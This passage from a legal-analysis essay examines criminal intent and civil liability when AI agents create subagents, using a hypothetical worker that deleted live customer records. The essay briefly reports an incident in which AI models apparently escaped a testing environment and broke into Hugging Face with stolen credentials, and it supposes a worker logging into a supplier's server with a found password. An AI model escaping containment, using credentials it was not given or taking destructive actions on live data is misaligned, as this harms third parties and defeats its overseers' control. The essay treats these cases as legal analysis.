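*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the difficulty goes deeper than missing guidance because the Act rests on three unstated assumptions: that a system can be given a boundary when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people involved have clearly separate roles. According to the paper, these assumptions are workable for many conventional systems but can easily fail for agents that act and adapt on their own.

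Nannini and colleagues trace part of the problem to the product-safety law that the Act builds on. Its test for modified software depends on whether an update changed the product's functions or performance in a way the manufacturer did not anticipate, whether the risk increased, and whether someone then supplied the modified product. This test suits updates made at a specific time, but an agent's behaviour can shift gradually without anyone updating it or supplying it again. The researchers call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

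CERRE shows how a combined system can change even when each part follows the rules. In its example, a hospital uses AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives a different pattern of scores from the one it was tested on, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Workers that pass reports to one another can spread errors in the same way.

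It is also hard to identify in advance everyone such a system might affect. A 2025 international standard for AI impact assessments includes a process for identifying affected people, but Nannini and colleagues find no method in it for identifying those affected only by a subagent's actions. The shop's customers were in that position. Someone reviewing the root agent's job would have identified the engineers as its users but might have missed the customers whose accounts a test script could delete.

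The main reply is that a provider can state a system's intended purpose without specifying the steps it will take. An agent that ranks job applicants is a hiring system whether it spawns one worker or forty, and its provider can know this before release. The Act's definition of an AI system also allows for varying degrees of autonomy and for behaviour that adapts after release, so a system that chooses its own steps is within what the legislators had in mind. Despite their criticism, Nannini and colleagues accept much of this, and they advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

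This reply works well for a hiring agent with a few narrow tools, but less well for an agent with a shell, because a list of everything a shell command might do would be almost endless. It also does not cover the code reviewer that begins to score programmers. That agent needs only the code and a record of who wrote it. A reviewer might reasonably have both, so an inventory of tools and data would not reveal the new use. The provider could reduce the risk by excluding staff assessment and testing whether the model stays within the exclusion, but those steps would not determine who is responsible if it does not.

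CERRE asks the Commission to clarify how responsibility is divided between the provider of such an agent and the organisation in whose environment it acts. It also suggests periodic reviews of whether many small changes together amount to a substantial modification. But it warns against defining substantial modification so broadly that companies avoid improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, are among the companies that gave support or input to the series that includes CERRE's paper. Still, the concern has some merit for agents that create workers. If every unfamiliar worker required a new conformity assessment, a provider could hardly offer a spawning permission in a high-risk system.

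## What does a permission setting show about its author's intent?

An engineer's private intentions don't change a system's intended purpose under the AI Act, but they can decide a criminal case. Serious crimes, and some civil wrongs, usually require proof of what the defendant wanted or knew. In a case about a spawning permission, a prosecutor would have to infer the author's state of mind partly from a few lines in a settings file.

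### Four mental states

The *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have adapted. Federal crimes have no general definitions of this kind, though federal courts often borrow the Code's. It defines four mental states. For the result of an action, they are, from most to least blameworthy:

- Purpose: causing the result is the person's "conscious object".
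- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act.
- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

In *Borden v. United States* (2021, reproduced on FindLaw), Justice Elena Kagan used two drivers to explain the difference between purpose and knowledge. One drives at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. The other, fleeing a crime, sees a pedestrian in the way and drives on, knowing he will run the pedestrian over. The second driver would have preferred a clear road, but Kagan treated both as using force against a person.

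English lawyers call the getaway driver's state of mind oblique intent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the standard example of someone who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber doesn't want the passengers to die but knows they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. Ashton adds that even if the bomb is unreliable, the bomber still intends the deaths, because they are almost certain if the plan succeeds.

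The Code considers each element of an offence separately. The engineers in the database case can therefore have one mental state about the existence of workers and another about the deleted records. Deleting one's own company's records is often not a crime, so this section uses the case only to classify states of mind.

The engineers wanted the agent to create workers, so they acted with purpose in that respect. They did not want to lose the records, and they were not practically certain that they would. The bomb example does not apply to them, since their aim was a finished review and most reviews finish without deleting anything. That leaves recklessness or negligence, depending on whether anyone on the team had thought about the live database. An engineer who noticed the connection and carried on was probably reckless. If nobody noticed, the team was at most negligent, and under the Code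 even negligence requires more than ordinary carelessness.

### Testing, warnings and defaults

Small changes to the facts move the engineers up or down this scale.

| Facts | Mental state about creating workers | Mental state about deleting records |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Original database case | Purpose | Negligence, or recklessness if someone had noticed the live connection |
| Builder saw workers run such scripts in testing | Purpose | Recklessness if the builder knew of the live connection; knowledge only if deletion was practically certain |
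| Builder raised the limit after a warning | Purpose | Recklessness if the warning concerned live data; little change if it concerned cost |
| Builder kept a vendor's default | Possibly none | Usually negligence at most |

Testing can show a builder in detail what workers do. In a Claude Code workflow, a user can open a worker and see its recent tool calls with their inputs, so an engineer who watched trial runs could have seen a worker execute a test script. Suppose the trials showed that a worker executes a destructive script in one run out of a thousand. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such script in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is 0.1% for a single run, about 63% for 1,000 runs and more than 99% for 5,000.

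Whether the builder knew that records would be lost depends on which conduct the court considers. Deletion was very unlikely in this morning's review alone, but practically certain over the 5,000 reviews for which the builder left the permission on. On this reasoning, treating the permission as the builder's act makes it easier to show that the builder knew about the harm, even though it may seem to distance the builder from any particular worker.

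A court might well resist that conclusion. A railway company can be almost sure that its trains will kill somebody this decade, but few people would say that it kills knowingly. Ashton makes a similar calculation when discussing recklessness. It fits better there, because a tiny risk in each action can add up to an unreasonable one when software repeats the action thousands of times.

The content of a warning matters more than the fact that the builder ignored it. Claude Code's "Large workflow" notice concerns the number of agents and the tokens they use. If a builder sees it and raises the concurrency limit, the notice can prove only that the builder knew runs were large. If a colleague had written that workers were running scripts against live data, and the builder had responded by allowing a third layer, the case for recklessness would be strong. Even if the extra layer caused nothing,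 it would be evidence that the builder knew of the danger and went ahead.

A builder who keeps the default may not know that workers can create other workers, in which case they have no purpose regarding the second layer. But the Code limits the protection that ignorance gives. When an offence requires knowledge of a fact, awareness of a high probability is enough, unless the person actually believes the fact to be false. That rule would cover an engineer who strongly suspects that the machine uses live data and avoids checking, but not one who never thought about the question. Ashton notes that US prosecutors have used a similar doctrine, wilful blindness, against company officers who delegate to subordinates to protect themselves.

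### What a limit proves

A depth limit of two is close to conclusive evidence that the builder who set it foresaw that the agent might create workers.

A permission setting is much weaker evidence of what its author intended the workers to do. Anthropic's reasons for its workflow caps are runaway loops, load on the user's machine and the cost of a runaway script, all of which would apply equally if every worker only counted words. They show concern about cost and resources, but no view about which workers would exist. A prosecutor could correctly point out that anyone who worries about runaway loops knows that the model sometimes does things nobody wants. But knowing that a model may create too many workers is very different from knowing that a worker may delete customer records.

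The closest court decision on what a protective limit proves comes from a contract dispute in Singapore. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for when the program had no market data. Nine months later, a fault at Quoine left the program without that data, and trades went through at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled them, arguing that they rested on a mistake that B2C2's side knew or should have known about.

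The courts looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. According to Kingsley Napley, a law firm, he testified that he had set upper and lower prices mainly to protect B2C2 from bad trades, and he had not ruled out trades at those prices. The trial court declined to infer that he knew such a trade could only be a mistake. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority on appeal upheld the result, using a test that covers both what the programmer knew and what he should have known.

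A depth limit resembles those price limits. A person sets it for protection, a rare event happens within it, and the other side argues that whoever set it must have had that event in mind. But B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output. SCL, a British society for technology law, suggests that the programmer's knowledge may be the wrong test where machine learning made the decision. A dynamic workflow's script is ordinary code, but Claude writes it, so a court looking for the programmer's state of mind would find either a model or an engineer who wrote none of the script.

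Other evidence can support stronger inferences. A builder who lists the permitted types of worker, and takes the editing tools away from one of them, has plainly thought about what workers do. A standing instruction to "run the matching test script if a finding is in doubt" is stronger evidence of intent. Under the Code, a conditional purpose still counts as purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law aims to prevent, so this builder would have wanted workers to run scripts when a finding was in doubt. That would not show that the builder wanted the scripts to run on live data.

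Records of consent also need careful reading. Claude Code's auto mode asks only before the first workflow launch and saves the user's consent, so an investigator might find a "yes" that the user gave for an unrelated task months before the harmful run.

A builder who tests the system and writes down the dangers leaves much more evidence of foresight than one who switches the permission on without testing it. Where liability requires knowledge, the second builder is better protected, which gives builders a reason not to test. Negligence liability weakens that incentive because it also covers dangers a builder should have known about.

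### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so a rule that requires intent could leave the use of AI outside the law. They propose two remedies that don't depend on finding actual intent. The law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. And where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, the law could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably.

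Their argument rests on why a defendant's actual state of mind ever matters in law. In US defamation law, for instance, a public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They say the best reason for this protection is that people would otherwise be afraid to speak. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be afraid.

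The essay predates most products that spawn workers, but it does allow for a model that writes prompts for another model. When an AI agent writes a harmful prompt, Ayres and Balkin would treat the case much like one involving a defective product. In the database case, the court would ask whether a reasonable builder would have left live records accessible to a worker, and it would not have to find an intention behind the third worker.

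But the liberty argument overlooks the engineer, who could face prison even if the program has no freedom to lose. Ayres and Balkin accept this point for people who write prompts themselves, and would apply the ordinary rules to them, with some adjustments, because people have intentions. They don't explain why an engineer who sets a permission should get less protection than a user who types a request. Their two examples, defamation and copyright, mainly concern compensation, where their proposal is more convincing than it is for imprisonment.

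A bill that two US senators introduced in December 2023 is an example of such a rule. As Ayres and Balkin describe it, the bill would have removed the state-of-mind requirement for certain securities law violations involving AI and made people liable unless they took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. The limits a builder sets would then matter as precautions, and nobody would need to infer the builder's state of mind from them.

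More recent work gives the machine's own behaviour a larger role. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which agents persist in goals and form strategies, and it proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The system would not become a legal person. Its conduct could be attributed to developers, deployers, integrators or users, according to the law firm Jones Walker. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) also proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability to people. Under these approaches, a court could use the root agent's plan as evidence of intent in a case involving a tree of workers, but it would still have to choose between the shop and the model maker.

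Shruti Rajagopalan doubts that legal personhood would help. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Rajagopalan observes that corporations, temple idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find and question. Some AI agents have no such person behind them. The shop's agent is an easier case because everyone knows who switched the permission on, and the dispute is over what that person intended.

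### Could a worker's written plan supply the intent?

A delegation prompt is a written plan, and courts rarely have anything so explicit from a human defendant. Ashton sees this as an advantage of algorithms, because an investigator can look inside them. On his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted otherwise.
2. It could observe or infer the result.
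3. By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
4. It aimed at the result, or had another action available that was less likely to cause it.

Ashton also counts any step that is necessary for an intended result as intended.

The third worker aimed to verify a finding. Doing so by running the script meant letting the code delete something, so the worker may have intended a deletion in Ashton's sense. But nothing suggests it had noticed that the accounts were live, so it did not foresee that real customers' records would be lost. The plan therefore doesn't supply the missing intent, though it would have if the logic worker had written, "Run the removal code on live accounts and see which ones disappear."

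The engineers could have made deletion less likely by withholding the shell. If they had also foreseen even a small chance of deletion, they would meet all four conditions of the definition and count as directly intending it. Ashton defends the second half of the last condition with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head, where it is reasonable to infer an aim from the action. But when people merely tolerate a risk, the condition fails to distinguish intent from recklessness.

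Even if a model explicitly planned to delete live records, its plan would not make the engineers guilty under present law. A person who deliberately uses a tool, or an unwitting human, to commit a crime is guilty only if that person intended the crime. An accomplice can be guilty of helping with someone else's crime, but Ashton points out that the other party must have committed one, which a model cannot do. If the law does not recognise the model's plan, no crime that requires intent has occurred, although the people involved may still be liable for their own recklessness or negligence.

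A workflow script can be evidence of what a user knew. A user who read a script's instruction to delete live accounts, and then chose to run the script, could hardly deny knowing what it would do.

### Hacking, spoofing and the word "designed"

The practical effect depends on how particular rules are worded. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, covers access to a computer without authorisation. It became the test case in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

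Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act for these incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, disagreed, arguing that only the first company could say it did not know its models were capable of this, so later incidents are at least knowing. But a company can know that a model is able to break in without knowing that it will. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes a better comparison from Jack Nelson, a security executive, who likened such a company to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. That owner is reckless because he foresees an escape but does not want one.

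One part of the Act does apply a recklessness standard, but only to the damage an intruder causes, and the access itself must still be intentional and without authorisation. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) write that such incidents raise the question of whether a company could be liable under the Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

Suppose the third worker had found a supplier's password in the project and used it to enter the supplier's server. If the engineers' act was granting the permission, they intentionally allowed workers to be created but did not access the server. If a court treats the composition as their act, the worker's login counts as their access, but they still did not know about the password. To convict them, the court would have to attribute the worker's information to them as well as its action.

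In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered who is responsible for an AI agent's access to a website, in a dispute over a shopping agent made by Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court considered Amazon unlikely to win because the user who gave the agent its task, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Applied literally to the shop, that reasoning would attribute the worker's access to the engineer who typed the review request, who knew even less about the worker than the colleagues who set the limits. But the cases differ because Perplexity's users had asked for the shopping, while nobody at the shop asked for a login to a supplier's server.

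The choice between permission and composition matters more for spoofing, which Ashton describes as placing market orders with the intent to cancel them before they execute, to mislead other traders. A trading firm's root agent might create one worker to place large orders and another to cancel them once the price moves. Each task is ordinary on its own, and the plan to mislead appears only in the root agent's output. If a court considers the permission, the firm set up workers that trade, and no person placed an order intending to cancel it. This is not spoofing, because only that intent distinguishes spoofing from normal trading. If the court considers the composition and accepts the root agent's plan as the firm's intent, the same orders are illegal. Under a rule like the one in the 2023 bill, the firm would have to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent them.

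Rules about things "designed to" do harm can still depend on what a person intended, even when they are applied to software and appear to concern only the product. The Model Penal Code gives "designed" the same meaning as "purposely", unless the context plainly requires another. If a statute used the word in this sense to ban software designed to break into computers, the shop's reviewer would be lawful even if its workers sometimes broke in, because that was no person's conscious object. A legislature that wanted to cover such a system would need a different test, such as what the software can foreseeably do.

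## Who is liable when a worker nobody specified causes harm?

The customers in the database case need a defendant, a legal reason for that defendant to pay, a causal link, and a loss that the law compensates. They don't have to prove that anyone wanted their records deleted. The shop will want to argue that the model chose the worker, so the deletion was not the company's doing. How much this argument helps depends on which legal claim the customers bring.

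| Route | What the customers must show | Does it help the shop that the model chose the worker? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agency law | Someone acting for the shop wronged them while doing the shop's work | The route fails for another reason: a worker is not a legal person |
| Negligence | The shop or the model maker was careless, and this foreseeably caused the loss | A little, in arguing about what was foreseeable |
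| US product liability | A defect in a commercially supplied product caused the loss | Hardly, though the shop has a different defence: it sold no product |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product caused a private loss of a listed kind | Hardly, except perhaps where a worker connects to an outside service |

### The rule on subagents

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. The person who gives the task is the principal, and the person who accepts it is the agent, a much older use of the word than the software industry's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main US rules. Courts often follow them, although they are not a statute.

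Under Section 3.15, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. That authority may be actual, based on what the principal has communicated to the agent, or apparent, based on what outsiders reasonably believe because of something the principal communicated.

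An agent normally has no power to delegate, as Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents*. The Restatement's commentary allows delegation when the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has communicated, that the principal consents, or when an emergency requires action and the agent cannot reach the principal. Section 2349 of the California Civil Code allows it when the act is purely mechanical, when only the subagent can lawfully perform the act, when local custom permits delegation, or when the principal has specially authorised it.

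If the root agent were a person, the spawning permission would authorise it to appoint workers about as clearly as a principal could. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, lists settings and permission toggles among the ways a principal can expressly give authority to an AI agent. The shop allowed two layers, so the logic worker would have had authority to appoint the third worker, just as the root agent had authority to appoint the first two.

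The analogy supports treating the permission as decisive, because section 3.15 requires authority to appoint but does not require the principal to approve or even know of the person appointed. Under section 2351 of California's code, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal in the same way as the original agent, while under section 2350 the principal "has no connection" with a subagent whom the agent had no authority to appoint. Under these rules, the shop could not disown the third worker merely because nobody there had heard of it.

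Authority to appoint a worker is different from authority to delete records, and nothing the shop communicated suggested that it wanted the deletion. But under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit while performing assigned work, even if the employer did not want those wrongs committed. If a junior engineer had carelessly run the removal script while verifying the finding, the shop would very probably have to pay.

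### Where the analogy breaks

Unlike a junior engineer, the third worker was a computer program, which cannot be an agent under the Restatement. An agency relationship requires the agent's consent, and both parties must be persons, such as individuals, companies or governments, that can hold rights and incur obligations. JOLT Digest, a publication of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, quotes the traditional view that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, the shop deleted the records with a tool, and the customers have to show that the shop itself did something wrong.

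Section 3.15 protects a principal by making the appointing agent responsible for the subagent's conduct. If a human contractor brings in a careless helper, the client can recover the loss from the contractor. But the shop can't recover anything from the root agent or the logic worker, because neither owns anything.

Applying the rules anyway could leave the customers worse off. Suppose the engineers had instructed the model not to create workers but left the spawning tool on, and the model ignored the instruction. Under section 2350, the root agent would be the worker's principal, and the shop would have no connection with the worker. The customers would have a claim only against software, and the shop would benefit from an instruction that the harness did not enforce.

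Kolt identifies a similar problem. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has over the agent's conduct, so applying agency law to AI unchanged would reward operators who failed to control their systems. A builder who set no limits on spawning would face less liability than one who supervised every layer.

For these reasons, Kolt uses agency law as a guide to the problems AI agents create and does not propose applying it to them directly. The common law gives some guidance on when an agent may appoint a subagent, but Kolt also asks whether an AI subagent should have to disclose what it knows only to the agent that created it or also to the human at the top, who may know far less. In the database case, the third worker reported only to the logic worker. A duty to inform the engineers directly would have helped only if the third worker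 had noticed that the data was live.

Agency law applies more naturally when the agent is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, job applicants allege that screening software Workday supplies to employers discriminated against them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Similarly, if the shop had hired a firm to review its code, and that firm had passed the work to a second firm, section 3.15 could apply without treating software as an agent. The first firm would then be responsible to the shop for the second firm's conduct, regardless of which workers their models created.

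### Negligence

Negligence is the customers' most straightforward claim. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the AI liability bill AB 316, a plaintiff in that state must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was the actual and proximate cause of the injury, and that damage resulted. Proximate cause depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable.

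The engineers would have breached their duty of care before the run, by giving workers a shell on a machine that used the live database when a practice copy would have cost little. They were employees doing the shop's work, so the shop is liable for their carelessness under the ordinary rule of employer liability. The customers therefore don't have to show whom the third worker acted for.

The shop's best argument from the model's choices is that the harm was unforeseeable, because no engineer could have predicted that a second-layer worker would verify a finding by running that script. But foreseeability in negligence generally concerns the kind of harm, and the defendant need not have predicted every step that led to it. It is a familiar danger that a person or program with a shell might run code that damages live data, and this is the usual reason for keeping practice copies. The argument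 would be stronger if the worker had got around a sound restriction by a method that security experts had never seen.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish negligent selection from negligent supervision by a principal. Negligent selection is a failure to take reasonable care in choosing an agent, which can include the original AI agent. Once that agent starts choosing others for subtasks, Gabison and Xian think the claim against the principal is more likely to be negligent supervision. In the database case, the customers would then focus less on why the shop picked this model and more on why nobody restricted or watched what its workers ran.

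Gabison and Xian add in a footnote that liability does not depend on whether the agents in a system have fixed or adaptive roles. They give no argument for this, and it is too broad as a general rule, because a builder can foresee more about a worker whose prompt it wrote. They are close to right in the database case, where the danger was about as easy to foresee as in the fixed pipeline.

Customers might have an easier case when a system is very opaque. Gabison and Xian suggest that a court unable to work out what happened may decide that the harm "speaks for itself" and infer carelessness from it. They add that courts could come to treat systems of many agents as a risky activity and impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Their analysis assumes systems of up to tens of agents, and they doubted that systems of a hundred or more would be widely used soon. Claude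 Code's workflows now allow 1,000 workers in a run, so courts may face the harder cases sooner than Gabison and Xian expected.

The customers would have a weaker negligence claim against the model maker. It trained the model to hand verification to a fresh worker, but that is often useful, and the maker did not know what the shop had connected to the machine. The customers would have to identify what a careful maker would have done differently, such as training the model to pass on warnings or to check for live data before running a script.

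Kolt proposes allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. The first criterion depends on what information each party has about the agent, including safety test results, and on its ability to change the design. The two criteria could assign liability to different companies here, because the shop could have disconnected the database in an afternoon, but the model maker probably has far more money. Kolt doesn't say which criterion should take priority, but if the richer company often had to pay, the shop would have less reason to disconnect the database.

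Kolt also sees a problem with agency law's standard of care, which rises with an agent's special skills. By analogy, courts might expect more from a specialised AI agent than from a general one, and large developers might then avoid building specialists. The same incentive could affect how builders use a spawning permission. A builder who defines a "database verifier" invites comparison with an expert, and can avoid it by leaving the model to use the general-purpose worker. Courts would do better to base the standard on the worker's task than on its label.

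### Defective design and component parts

In US law, a product can be defective in its design, its manufacture or its warnings. As Gabison and Xian explain, anyone the product harms can make a claim against any company in the supply chain. Courts usually apply strict liability, but for design defects many ask whether a safer alternative existed, which resembles a negligence test. Whether a particular piece of software is a product or a service remains a question of fact, and harm from a service is usually judged under negligence.

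The shop can easily answer such a claim because it built the reviewer for its own use and never sold it. The model maker did supply something commercially, and so would a vendor that sold the shop a finished reviewer. Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to argue that such a vendor's agent lacked guardrails, did not require human approval for high-stakes actions, or had not been tested against foreseeable misuse. A safer reviewer would let its verifiers work only on a copy of the data. Arguing that the model chose the verifier would help the vendor little, because the complaint would be that the design let any verifier reach live records.

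Claims against the model maker raise the component-parts doctrine. Under this doctrine, a company that supplies a sound component is generally not liable for a defective product that someone else makes with it, unless the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. The shop's engineers connected the model to the harness, the shell and the machine, so they would usually be considered the assemblers, and the model maker the supplier of a component that may have worked as intended.

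Srinivasan, in a post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that this doctrine does not fit systems whose agents choose other agents. The doctrine assumes components are "static and predetermined", whereas a coordinating agent selects specialists during the run. In Srinivasan's example, Company X's agent hands a task to Company Y's agent, which calls Company Z's agent, and the interaction between the agents causes harm. No person chose the combination, so a court would have to decide whether Company X was the assembler of a product whose parts it never specified.

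The argument contains two claims, that nobody fixed the parts in advance and that nobody chose their combination. In the database case, only the second is true. One company's model powered every worker, and the engineers had selected that model, the harness and the tools before the run, but no person chose the arrangement of three workers. A court could treat that arrangement as something the finished product did and still identify the shop as the assembler.

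In an intermediate case, a builder approves ten models from different companies and lets a directing model choose among them. The builder can still test each model, but may be unable to test every combination. Srinivasan's argument applies fully only when an agent can find and hire outside agents that the builder has never reviewed. Even then, a court could examine the builder's decision to let the agent do so.

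Herbosch (2025) is more confident in existing law, arguing in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that their complexity and opacity call for targeted refinements. Courts already handle uncertain causation in medical cases, for example, where a patient might have recovered or died whatever the doctor did. Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That could help customers who trace a worker's mistake to bad data, but it fits poorly where a developer rewarded delegation, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.5, because a habit trained on purpose looks more like a matter of design.

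Srinivasan's point about evidence holds even with a single supplier, because the customers need to know what instructions passed between the agents to show whether the model, the shop's standing instructions or the tools caused the deletion. Srinivasan therefore proposes a legal duty to log every handoff, a standard way to link each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is a rebuttable presumption that the "orchestrating agent's developer" bears primary responsibility. That phrase would need a definition, because in the database case it could mean the company that trained the model or the shop that assembled the agent.

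The rule for dividing liability matters most when one defendant cannot pay. Suppose the customers lost $200,000 and a court assigned 75% of the fault to the shop and 25% to the model maker. If each pays only its share and the shop is bankrupt, the customers receive $50,000. Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the whole loss, so the customers could collect all $200,000 from the model maker, which would then have to seek the shop's share from the bankrupt shop. Gabison and Xian expect courts to use this rule when they cannot separate the causes. They also warn against placing all the liability on whoever is responsible for the coordinating agent, since that would give the makers of the other agents no incentive to improve them.

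Contracts can move the loss between companies. The shop might require the model maker to cover damage from unauthorised actions, or the model maker might disclaim liability for that damage and require the shop to have a person oversee the system. As Frankfurt Kurnit points out, such terms do not bind consumers, who can still sue either company.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. This covers both the shop and the model maker, so neither could defend itself in California by saying that the model created the third worker by itself.

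The legislature acted before anyone had tested this defence in court. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), describes the aim as stopping defendants from presenting an AI's conduct as an "independent cause" that breaks the chain between their own carelessness and the injury. It cites the nearest precedent, a Canadian tribunal's decision against Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information about discounts. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

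The ban still lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". The shop could not tell a jury that the model acted alone, but it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected a code review to run the removal code on live data. Both arguments describe the same event, so judges will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability is the banned defence reworded. The legislature's analysis doesn't settle this, because it describes the bill as seeking to foreclose the contention that an AI "acted unforeseeably", while the enacted text preserves evidence of foreseeability.

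The shop and the model maker could also blame each other. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill does not show how courts should compare fault among several parties, and the final text still gives no method. Srinivasan similarly criticises the law for not specifying which of several companies loses the defence. As worded, the section denies the defence to every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, but it leaves open how they share the damages.

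AB 316 also does not supply a missing part of the customers' case. The Assembly committee stressed that the bill does not change the basis for liability, though it thought the bill could matter most where an AI's actions cannot be traced to a human design choice. But if the shop had taken every reasonable precaution and a worker had still found a way to delete the records, a negligence claim would fail because nobody was careless, and the shop would not need to blame the model.

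### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law offers a route to liability that does not depend on carelessness. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Suppose the shop is in the EU and starts using its code reviewer in January 2027.

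The directive treats software as a product and covers companies that develop products for their own use, so the shop would count as the manufacturer of its reviewer even though it never sold a copy. If the engineers had used a free, open-source harness that volunteers supplied outside any commercial activity, the volunteers would not be liable for a fault in it, but the shop could be.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to "acquire new features" after release. A worker with a new task might count as a new feature, though the directive does not mention systems that create their own workers. Either way, the customers would not have to show who chose the worker. A code reviewer that can delete live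 customer records is less safe than people are entitled to expect, whether an engineer or a model wrote its prompt.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. The shop could not use this exemption, even though the harmful worker did not exist until months after release, because it does not cover defects due to software within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates, and the shop runs the reviewer and can change it at any time. The exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, would not help the shop either, since the danger of a shell on a live system was well known.

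The definition of control gives builders one possible defence. Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrates it, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. The preamble adds that merely providing the technical possibility of a connection, or failing to prohibit it, is not consent. The shop's engineers integrated the model, so its workers are within the shop's control. But suppose a worker connects to an outside company's data-cleaning service that the engineers never considered, and a fault in that service deletes the records. The shop could argue that it only made the connection possible, and the customers could reply that the shop's own product made the connection, so the shop did too. The directive does not settle which is right, so it is unclear whether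 the shop is liable for the service's fault as well as for its own design.

The model maker could be liable as a component manufacturer if a defect in the model made the reviewer defective. It has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product, and it would point to the shell and the live database. If both companies are liable, their liability is joint and several, so the customers can claim full compensation from either, and no contract term can take that right away.

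The rules on evidence favour people who cannot see inside the system. Once customers have presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the shop to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the shop fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the customers show that what they allege is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The shop can rebut any of these presumptions.

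These rules matter when the delegation prompts are unavailable. If the shop had used OpenAI's multi-agent beta, which encrypts messages between agents, it might have no readable copy of the prompts to disclose. That would probably not count as withholding evidence, but the customers could still argue that the missing prompts made proof excessively difficult. A shop that could not explain why its worker ran the script would also struggle to rebut the presumption.

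Even so, the customers may recover nothing under the directive, because it compensates private individuals for destroyed data but not for data used for professional purposes. According to the preamble, data used even partly for such purposes falls outside the directive. The shop uses its account records for business, though the records may seem personal to the customers, and the directive doesn't make clear whose use counts. Customers who had uploaded family photographs for printing would have a better argument than customers who lost an order history, though not if the shop could restore the files from a backup at no cost to them. Customers who can't recover under the directive may still bring claims under national negligence law, contract law and data protection law.

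## How can a builder settle more of the composition in advance?

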